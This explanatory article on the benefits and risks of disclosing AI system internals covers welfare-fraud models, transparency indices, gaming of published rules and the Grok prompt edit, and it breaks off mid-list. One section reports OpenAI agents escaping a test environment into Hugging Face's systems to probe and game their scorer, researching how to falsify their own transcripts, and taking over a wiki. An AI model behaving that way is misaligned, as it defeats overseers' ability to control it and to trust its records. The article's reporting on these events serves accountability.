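# Can AI Transparency Go Too Far? Disclosing the Internals of AI Systems to Regulators and the Public

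## What can be disclosed about an AI system, and who reads it

AI transparency means making information about an AI system available to people outside the organisation that built or runs it. Researchers, campaigners and governments have called for it since automated systems began to help decide who gets a loan or leaves prison early, and these calls have grown as the large models behind chatbots have spread. The companies that build these models publish some of what they know about them, share some privately with governments or hired testers, and withhold the rest. Most public debate is about whether they withhold too much. A smaller body of work is about whether disclosure can itself cause harm and, if so, which disclosures to which audiences cause it.

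Disclosure here means any release of an AI system's internals outside the organisation, from a file that one inspector reads under a confidentiality agreement to a public web page. The internals are everything behind the answers that a user sees.

### The internals

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and they hold what it has learned. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, examine its internal calculations, or train it further, for instance to remove its refusals of dangerous requests. Some companies put the weights online for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight". A company cannot take the weights back once others have copied them.

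The architecture is the design for how a model's weights are combined with its input to produce an output, and the code is the software that trains and runs the model. Researchers can use them to check a developer's account of its methods, and rivals can use them to avoid some trial and error. Producing a working model also requires either the weights or the data and computing power to train new ones.

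Training data is the text, images and other material the model learned from. An author can search it for her books. A tester can check whether it contained the questions from a published exam. If it did, a high score on that exam is weak evidence of the model's ability.

Companies also give a model standing instructions, called the "system prompt", which it receives before each user's question. The prompt shows what the company wants the model to favour or avoid, but it also gives the exact wording of the rules to anyone trying to get round them. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. An overseer who reads it may find plans to cheat on a task, but a competitor can use the same text to train a cheaper model.

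Developers can also disclose test results and risk assessments. They usually publish a selection in a system card, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as a description of a system's properties and risk profile. Internal risk reports can also describe where the safeguards are weak, which is useful to both regulators and attackers. Companies also have information about how they use their own models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) include in this how long a model works without a person steering it, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and which employees have access. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally.

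### The readers

Regulators can order changes, so they need enough detail to tell whether a company has complied. Outside examiners, who independently test a system or check a developer's claims, often need access to the system more than documents about it. Academic researchers want to repeat results. A person affected by a system's decision, such as a credit applicant, needs only the reason for that decision and a way to contest it.

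Publication currently serves the general public less well than its other audiences. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy, but only 29% of users knew of system cards or had used one, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. System cards therefore do little to inform most users directly. Only 28% of users thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The policymakers' figures are the least reliable because the team recruited that group mainly through personal contacts. The survey also measured what people believed was available, which can differ from what companies had published. For example, 121 of the 400 respondents could not say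 whether independent audits existed for the tool they used.

Published information also reaches unintended readers, including competitors. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) gives an example involving child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If developers document which safeguards a model has against such material, responsible buyers can use that information to choose a well-protected model, but offenders can use it to find an unprotected one. Charnock and colleagues add that details of safeguards could help an AI model with undesirable goals evade them. Developers train almost all models on publicly available data, much of it from the web, so a published description of a monitoring system can end up in the training data of a model that the system later monitors.

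### Who benefits from an explanation

The intended reader of a disclosure may not be the person it helps. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, set out eight purposes that explaining an algorithm might serve. Six of them he considered broadly good for society, as long as the explanation is faithful:

- helping developers to debug a system
- helping users to predict what it will do
- helping society to understand its strengths and limits
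- letting a person check and challenge one decision
- letting an expert audit a decision after something has gone wrong
- supporting safety tests

The other two are to make users comfortable enough to keep using a system and to lead them into some action, such as a purchase. In both cases the user is the audience, but the company that deploys the system benefits.

Weller illustrated the danger with a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier to make a few copies. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in, compared with 94% when they said they were in a rush. When they said they needed the machine "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% did. A company could reassure its users with equally empty explanations. It could also choose whichever accurate explanation suits it, and an accuracy check would not catch that.

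Weller also argued that transparency is often a means to something else. People ask to understand self-driving cars largely because they want them to be safe. If a car passes demanding tests, as aircraft autopilots do, and accidents prove extremely rare, he thought it might make sense to go ahead without full transparency. He also thought that working directly on safety might save more lives than trying to understand every calculation. This works well for cars because people can see and count crashes, but less well for a system that wrongly turns down loan applicants, who may never learn that they were wronged. Outsiders may need to see some of that system's internals before they can count the harm.

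### How true information can leave everyone worse off

Weller showed that the idea of too much transparency is at least coherent, using Frank Kelly's version of a road traffic puzzle that the mathematician Dietrich Braess published in 1968.

Six cars must cross a road network from start to finish, through either a northern or a southern junction. Each route has one narrow stretch, which takes 10 time units multiplied by the number of cars on it, and one wide stretch, which takes 50 units plus 1 for every car on it. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. Three cars take each route, and each car takes (10 × 3) + (50 + 3) = 83 units. Nobody switches, because an extra car would make the other route slower.

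Now suppose the drivers learn of an existing link road from the northern junction to the southern one, which takes 10 units plus 1 for every car on it. One northern driver switches to the first narrow stretch, the link and the second narrow stretch, which takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 units and saves her 2. But this puts a fourth car on the southern route's narrow stretch, so the three southern drivers now need 53 + 40 = 93 units each. One of them switches to the link as well, which cuts her time to 92 and puts a fourth car on the northern route's narrow stretch. Each of the three routes now has two cars and takes 92 units, and no driver can do better by switching.

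| Who knows of the link road | Northern route | Link road | Southern route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 cars, 83 units each | no cars | 3 cars, 83 units each |
| One northern driver | 2 cars, 82 units each | 1 car, 81 units | 3 cars, 93 units each |
| Everyone | 2 cars, 92 units each | 2 cars, 92 units each | 2 cars, 92 units each |

Everyone received true information, acted on it sensibly, and lost 9 units as a result. In a variant, roadworks have an even chance of adding 30 units to the link. If drivers know only the odds, the link looks too slow on average, so they avoid it and their average stays at 83. If they learn each day whether the works are on, they avoid the link on bad days and crowd onto it on good ones, and their average rises to 87.5.

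The size of the loss depends on the numbers used in the example. In a similar network in *On Information Controls* (2026), again with a road that existed all along, disclosure raises every driver's travel cost from 1.5 to 2. The network's layout determines whether a loss is possible at all. In *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues studied drivers who receive extra route information, as from a satellite navigation service. They proved that the information can never leave those drivers worse off in one class of simply structured networks, and that in every network outside the class it will do so for some set of travel costs.

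The example doesn't show how often disclosure about AI does harm. It applies only when readers act on what they learn for their own advantage and slow others down by doing so. Competitors and attackers fit that description. A road inspector who learned of the link would not add a car to it and might well close it. Selective disclosure also harms some drivers. In the middle row of the table, the one informed driver gains 2 units while three others lose 10 each.

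### What "too much" means

Disclosure goes too far when revealing one more item to one more audience does more harm than good. For the same document, the answer can differ between a regulator and the public, depending on what each already knows and the form in which they receive it. A general verdict for or against transparency is therefore of little use.

Charnock and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing several items, including the share of a company's computing used to run models for its own research and operations. Outsiders could use this figure to judge how capable those models are and how fast the company is automating its research. Rivals could also learn something about the company's strategy, and might respond to a sharp rise by speeding up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a high-level or normalised summary and, where that isn't enough,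 giving the figures to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality. They think this approach can handle most of the risks they identify, but they base that judgement on plausible harms, and measured harms would be better evidence. Companies that don't want to be examined have an incentive to overstate the risks.

### How much developers disclose now

The most detailed count of what companies disclose comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 and still the latest edition a year later, checked 13 companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators of public disclosure. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, Writer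 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each.

Companies disclosed the least about what went into their models. On average, they met 15% of the indicators on the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and 26% of those on computing power, compared with 75% of those on safeguards for products built with the model. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four assessed risks before release and published the results at release. Companies gave mostly commercial reasons for withholding information, and sometimes cited security. Yet eight described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they withhold other information.

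The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the sharp drop in 2025 comes from a harder test and lower company participation. Wan and colleagues changed most of the test, with 55 of the 100 indicators new and only nine unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the contacted companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

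IBM met every indicator on data, computing and the other resources used to build its model, while Mistral and Midjourney met none, which suggests that company policy explains much of the difference. The largest developers might still lose more than IBM did by disclosing as much. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at about $10 million, and such a model involves fewer secrets that a rival or an attacker would want.

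Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored below the average even though they let anyone download the weights of their flagship models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that their developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and the number of weights.

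## How disclosure makes companies and agencies answerable

Publishing information about an AI system makes the organisation responsible for it answerable only if people act on that information. Someone outside the organisation has to read the information, understand it and find a fault. Someone with power over the organisation then has to act on the fault, and the organisation has to change what it does.

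Much of what researchers know about how disclosure makes companies and agencies answerable comes from older examples, such as food labels and company accounts. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil analysed 18 policies that require disclosure for a specific public purpose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that such policies often fail, and some backfire, because the information is poor or those disclosing it find loopholes. To work, a policy has to last and suit the people who will use the information.

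Graham later applied these lessons to AI in *Disclosure Dilemmas*. In theory, comparable information changes what people buy, and companies respond by making safer products. But companies may shape the rules to suit themselves or publish in a form that few people can use. Buyers may have no time to read the information and no real alternative, and companies may lack the means or the will to improve. Graham therefore thinks the important question is whether the information becomes broader, more accurate and more widely used over the years. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, for example, at first set no standard format for company accounts and left out railroads and banks. Over the following decades, investors supported wider rules, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on them, and Congress strengthened them after successive crises.

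A welfare claimant is in a weaker position than an investor because she cannot take her claim to another city. Better-informed choices cannot protect her, so someone else has to find the fault in the system and act on it.

### Obtaining and testing a welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It ran them through 500 decision trees, which are short sequences of questions, and combined the results into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average. Some investigations involved home visits, and some people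 lost their benefits because of small errors.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how journalists led by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the system. They contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave them this much access, after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. The city first released the source code, the list of inputs, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists, and later the model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The journalists found real rows of data, without names or postcodes, in the code behind the charts. Rotterdam said this "should not have happened". *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

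To measure how a characteristic such as gender affected the scores, the journalists made two copies of the data, one with everyone changed to a man and the other with everyone changed to a woman. They left everything else the same, so any difference in the results had to come from gender. They then ran both copies through the model and counted how many people scored above the city's threshold for high risk. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. Using the same method, the journalists found that it was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch, and more than five times as likely to flag migrant mothers as single Dutch men.

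The documents exposed other faults. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Age influenced the score more than any other input, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27. The code also included a script to check whether the model selected too many people from particular groups, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

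Even so, Braun and colleagues could not show that the model wrongly accused more women than men, because the city withheld the records of who had committed fraud. The newsroom ProPublica had outcome records when it investigated COMPAS, an American system that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. It compared the scores with what defendants did later and found that the system wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Outcome records can be more useful than the model itself for studying its mistakes.

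Rotterdam put its model on hold in mid-2021, more than a year before it agreed to give the model to the journalists. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) nonetheless states that their 2023 investigation eventually forced the city to suspend the system. An account of the case published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the pause to external auditors with government backing, who had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data risked biased results. Rotterdam also told the journalists that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove.

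Auditors and city staff were therefore the decisive readers. The journalists gave much more detail about what was wrong, and the city accepted their overall findings. The city said it wanted "maximum transparency" in the replacement it was building, but declined to share any details of it.

### Deciding what counts as a fault

Amsterdam was far more open about Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the newsroom asked for the code and documents in January 2023 and the city complied immediately. The journalists soon understood that the city was open because it had worked hard on fairness and was confident in the result. Organisations that expect to look good have the most reason to volunteer information, so voluntary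 disclosure may leave the worst systems hidden.

Smart Check used a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain. Its 15 inputs did not include gender, nationality or age. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on real applications. Investigators checked the model's choices, and the test had no consequences for the applicants. The table compares how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, using four measures of fairness.

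| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Among flagged applicants, share flagged wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Among applicants who needed no investigation, share flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The third measure shows the model treating Dutch applicants worse, since its flags on them were more often mistaken. Three other measures show it treating non-Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. People can therefore read the same accurate figures and disagree about whether they reveal a fault.

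The city did find a bias by its chosen measure, and tried to correct it by changing how much each past case counted in training. In tests, the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. The city then piloted the model on all incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government systems, dates it to April to July. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had built the model to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than before. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was dropping the project.

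The city had heard strong objections much earlier. It presented the plan in autumn 2021 to its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. According to the Pulitzer Center account, the council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to exclude age. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council understood the information it had been given, but it could only advise, and the city went ahead.

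Smart Check ended because the city tested it and was prepared to act on the results. The journalists published their analysis in June 2025, about a year and a half later. Their work let outsiders check the city's account of the failure, with some limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, the city ran them on its own computers, and the journalists received only totals, which they had to trust. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, although the differences were small and the journalists saw no sign of manipulation.

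### Reconstructing an incident from written reasoning

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks with software tools and little human direction. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. The three spent six days on its premises.

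METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, each with an agent's actions and full chain of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

A record of commands can show what an agent did, but the chains of thought gave evidence of why. Many agents had received tasks they could not complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to trick the software that scored them. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. It also found that agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some researched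 how to alter their own transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them.

These findings affect the remedy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident primarily as a security issue, and later as the result of models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. Better isolation addresses the first problem, but the second also calls for changes in training. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. He was criticising a later OpenAI model whose design makes part of its reasoning harder to read.

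Even with access to the transcripts, the investigators found them hard to use. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, though the only falsifications METR saw were small and obvious experiments. To use disclosures on this scale, readers need a great deal of computing power and time to check the results.

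OpenAI also kept considerable control over the investigation. It set the period the investigators could cover. Its own response and planned remedies were out of scope, and it could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty of them into the public version. METR stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its findings, but acknowledged that its judgement calls about drafting and redaction had taken into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

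The public would have learned much less from the company alone. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own report contained essentially no verbatim model reasoning. The report did reveal an important failure. OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

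State and federal officials were already paying attention. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that in early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach. In September, Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called it reckless to have continued testing after the behaviour was detected, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). The disclosure that testing had continued became a ground for official scrutiny within about two weeks. In Europe the same fact may carry less legal weight because, as Constantin noted, EU rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed, which it used only internally.

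In its technical report, OpenAI promised to tighten network restrictions, increase monitoring of chains of thought and centralise its process for handling incidents. METR's investigation did not cover these plans, so it provides no evidence that they will work.

All of this scrutiny depended on outsiders knowing that something had happened. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, described another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about the takeover for many months before it became public, and no regulator or examiner could have asked about it during that time.

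### Publishing a chatbot's instructions

Some disclosures place very little burden on a company. On 14 May 2025 someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the chatbot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, the company said the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said it would publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists two further measures: new checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for problems around the clock.

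Publishing a text file gives away no weights or training data, and it lets outsiders object to an instruction the company adopted deliberately. It would do less to expose a secret edit like the one in May, because readers cannot tell from the file whether it matches the prompt Grok is actually using. Users had discovered the problem from Grok's answers. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mainly technical instructions in the published versions and no evidence of the political influence. xAI had not explained how an unauthorised person had gained such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first. An edit history showing who approved each change would have answered more of those questions. It would have been especially useful because xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for another failure that February, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

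### Three gaps in disclosure laws

Laws can require companies to disclose information they would rather keep private. California's AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI post high-level summaries of their training data, and the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for general-purpose models. Shen and colleagues argue that such policies rest on three fallacies, which they describe as gaps between what people expect from disclosure and what it delivers.

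The "specification gap" is the gap between a law's purpose and the information it requires. Suppose a woman wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her personal data. AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its datasets include personal information, but she can't learn from a "yes" whether they include hers. She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a document and learn whether the training data contains it. A researcher with a different question might need samples of the data, or all of it. A company can fully comply with a law that asks for descriptions without answering either person's question.

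Even when a developer discloses the right kind of information, that information may be false. This problem is called the "enforcement gap". Outsiders can rarely check statements about training data by questioning the finished model. A model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so a failure to extract a book does not prove that the developer left the book out. Questioning the model also cannot establish whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned. An inspector with access to the data can test whether the developer used the files it disclosed, but will find it much harder to show that the developer used no others. Enforcement may therefore have to start with complaints from workers or suppliers who know that a statement is untrue.

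Finally, a disclosure can be relevant and accurate and still change nothing. Shen and colleagues call this the "impact gap". They cite research by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who found that most people neither understand nor benefit from the mass of information that laws require companies to give them. They also cite Monika Zalnieriute's warning that disclosure can serve large technology companies by creating an illusion of change. A law that relies on individual readers is especially likely to have this problem.

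Shen and colleagues see two ways to narrow the specification gap. Lawmakers could demand more revealing disclosures, which would further reduce privacy and commercial secrecy, or researchers could develop ways to verify a company's claims while revealing less. The second option still depends on technical advances for the many claims that outsiders can't currently verify.

### Seeing a system and governing it

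Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, whose work Shen and colleagues draw on, objected more generally that people often treat seeing inside a system as the same as understanding and governing it. An algorithm works as part of an organisation, and its code does not show who chose its purpose, who may overrule it or who benefits from its mistakes. Disclosure also achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. For example, Amsterdam's Participation Council saw enough of the plan for Smart Check to object to it but could not stop it.

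Defenders of transparency can accept all of this and reply that disclosure is not at fault. If a regulator ignores evidence of harm, the remedy is a better regulator, and hiding the evidence would make matters worse. Courts, parliaments and journalists cannot question a decision they know nothing about. Not every citizen needs to understand a model file, because specialists can examine it and warn others. Original records are particularly valuable for this because an organisation can mislead more easily when it supplies only its own explanation.

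The reply is persuasive, but disclosure of internals is not always a precondition of accountability. Users noticed Grok's strange answers without seeing its prompt, and ProPublica found unequal errors by comparing risk scores with later events. Internals matter more when someone needs to know why a system failed or whether a proposed repair addresses the cause. Disclosure does not always have to be public, as Rotterdam's auditors showed. Public disclosure matters most when the people with inside knowledge have not acted on it. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May, but the company did not have to explain to a senator why testing continued until it had published that fact.

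## Gaming by people and firms that know how they are judged

When a lender publishes its rule for approving loans, both critics and applicants can learn it. Some applicants may then change whatever the rule measures without becoming more likely to repay. This is gaming, which means getting a better result from a rule without improving the quality that the rule exists to detect. Companies and agencies often cite it as a reason for secrecy. The danger is real, but its size depends on which features people can change, how difficult or expensive the change is, and what they would do if they had to guess the rule.

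### How applicants respond to a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard mathematical form. It begins with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books in an applicant's home to predict success. If the school announces this, parents can buy large numbers of books and leave them unread, and the count soon predicts very little.

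In the model, an organisation publishes a rule f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for every possible set of features. A person starts with features x, such as her income and the number of credit cards she holds. She can change them to a different set y at a cost c(x, y), and she chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance is worth 2 more to her than rejection, so she changes her features only if she can get accepted at a cost of less than 2. If the rule already accepts her, she does nothing. The organisation knows the costs of such changes before it chooses f, and wants f to give the right answer about people as they were before they changed anything.

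The organisation can predict the gaming and allow for it. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those with a true score above 50 are good risks. Each extra point costs an applicant 0.2 and a loan is worth 2 to them, so nobody will buy ten points or more. If the lender publishes a pass mark of 50, everyone above 40 gets a loan. If it publishes a pass mark of 60, an applicant on 55 pays 1 for five points and passes, while an applicant on 45 would have to pay 3 and gives up. The lender then accepts all the good risks and nobody else, even though every applicant knows the rule. However, good applicants between 50 and 60 must pay for cosmetic changes to get a loan they deserved anyway.

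The real costs of gaming are more complicated than this. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some kinds of cost, but proved that in general even coming close to the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested their approach on spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Gaming has a natural cost there, since a spammer who removes the link to his malware defeats the purpose of the message. Their rule did better than a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming and got the spammers' costs partly wrong.

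Hardt and colleagues did not think secrecy was a robust alternative, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. But they acknowledged that some rules might work well only if they stay secret.

### Two loan rules compared

Suppose 100 people apply for loans. The lender keeps its rule secret and approves 60 of them, of whom 54 repay. The rule gives some weight to a proxy for creditworthiness that applicants can easily change, such as holding several credit cards. The lender then publishes the rule, and 20 of the 40 rejected applicants open new cards and qualify. Only 5 of those 20 repay. The lender has now made 80 loans, 59 of which are repaid, and its repayment rate has dropped from 90% to about 74%.

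The lender could instead replace the credit cards with a feature that people can change only by becoming more creditworthy, such as the amount they already owe. If twenty rejected applicants again change the feature to pass, they do it by paying off debts, which leaves them better able to repay a new loan. If 18 of them repay, the same share as among the original borrowers, the lender has 72 good loans out of 80.

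| | Loans made | Loans repaid | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rule | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Published rule, cheap proxy | 80 | 59 | about 74% |
| Published rule, feature tied to creditworthiness | 80 | 72 | 90% |

Even when the proxy is easy to game, publication lets five people who would have repaid all along get loans that the secret rule denied them. But it also leads to 15 new defaults, and most lenders would consider that a bad trade. The middle row shows only the first round, however. A lender that sees its repayment rate fall will stop counting credit cards, so the lasting damage depends on whether it can find something better to measure.

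### The price of opacity

Many people who don't know a rule guess at it and adjust their features accordingly, although the loan example assumes they don't. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) point to the large amount of online advice on improving credit scores, even though the scoring formulas are secret. In Germany, volunteers pooled their own data to try to reverse-engineer the scoring system of the credit bureau SCHUFA.

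A small error in guessing a hidden pass mark can lead to many wrongful rejections. Suppose the lender with a pass mark of 60 hides it, and applicants compare notes with friends and conclude that it is 57. A good applicant on 55 pays to raise her score to 57 and fails. Another on 58 thinks she already qualifies, does nothing and also fails. The three-point error leads the lender to reject every good applicant between 50 and 60. If applicants had guessed 63 instead, only good applicants between 50 and 53 would have lost out, because they would have thought the mark was out of reach and given up.

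Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the rule's error rate when people respond to their guess of it, minus its error rate when they respond to the published rule. If it is positive, the organisation makes fewer mistakes by publishing. They prove that it must be positive whenever the share of people whose outcome changes under secrecy is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct only the published rule's mistakes, so every other outcome it changes is a new mistake. Suppose the published rule gets 5% of people wrong, and hiding it changes the result for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 points are corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

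They then ran simulations with 20,222 examples from Prosper, a site where people lend to one another. The simulated applicants could alter six features, including their available credit and number of credit inquiries, and each learned about the rule from a sample of other people's features and results. When the samples were small, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. When each applicant had 4,096 examples, far more than a real borrower could collect from friends, secrecy still lowered it by about 4 points.

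Secrecy also hurt qualified applicants. With small samples, roughly half of those who would have passed under the published rule failed under the secret one. Prosper's data included a social network, which made it possible to follow individual cases. One user would have got a loan on her true features, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused. Secrecy therefore favours people who know many successful applicants.

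These results apply to a lender that has already raised its pass mark to allow for informed gaming and then also hides the rule. They do not apply to the lender with the easily gamed proxy, which had made no such allowance. Hiding the rule can also reduce a lender's errors (a negative "price of opacity"), as Ghalme and colleagues showed with examples. And the Prosper simulations counted a decision as "correct" if it matched the site's own risk score, whether or not the borrower repaid the loan.

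*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an organisation that makes repeated decisions and may update its rule each time. If it hides the current rule, people respond to a weighted average of the old ones, much as students prepare for a university's past admission cutoffs. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly they forget old rules. The paper proves that hiding the rule can multiply the organisation's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Under other conditions, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look identical. One reason for the extra mistakes is that people responding to an outdated rule may change their features for no benefit, which makes them harder to classify. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often hiding the rule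 does this much harm.

### When publication improves prediction

Publishing a rule can also change what people choose to work on. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) models an employer that scores job candidates on two kinds of feature. Causal features, such as relevant training, make someone better at the job, while correlational features only tend to accompany ability.

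When the employer publishes its algorithm, weak candidates copy the correlational features, which then no longer distinguish them from strong candidates. Strong candidates then have a reason to improve on the causal features, which weak candidates find harder to match. The employer may get better workers and, in some cases, more accurate predictions than it made when the algorithm was secret. This can happen even when the correlational features take almost no effort to fake and previously accounted for most of the algorithm's predictive power.

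Candidates do not always share the gain. Someone the employer would have hired anyway may now have to pay for a course to stay ahead of the imitators. Carnegie Mellon University, where three of the four researchers worked, says in its summary that the study left out other reasons for secrecy, including privacy and competition.

The theory therefore supports secrecy most strongly when a rule relies on something that is easy to fake and that people would not otherwise guess, and when the organisation has nothing better to measure. It does not support a general presumption that secrecy protects accuracy.

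### Three conditions for risky disclosure

Regulators need something they can apply without solving a mathematical model. Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command writing in a personal capacity, proposed a test in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026). He distinguishes "audit transparency", which shows a system's design, data and outcomes to regulators, from "operational transparency", which shows its decision criteria to the people it judges. He considers operational transparency risky when three conditions hold together:

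- the people judged have strong incentives to optimise against the system
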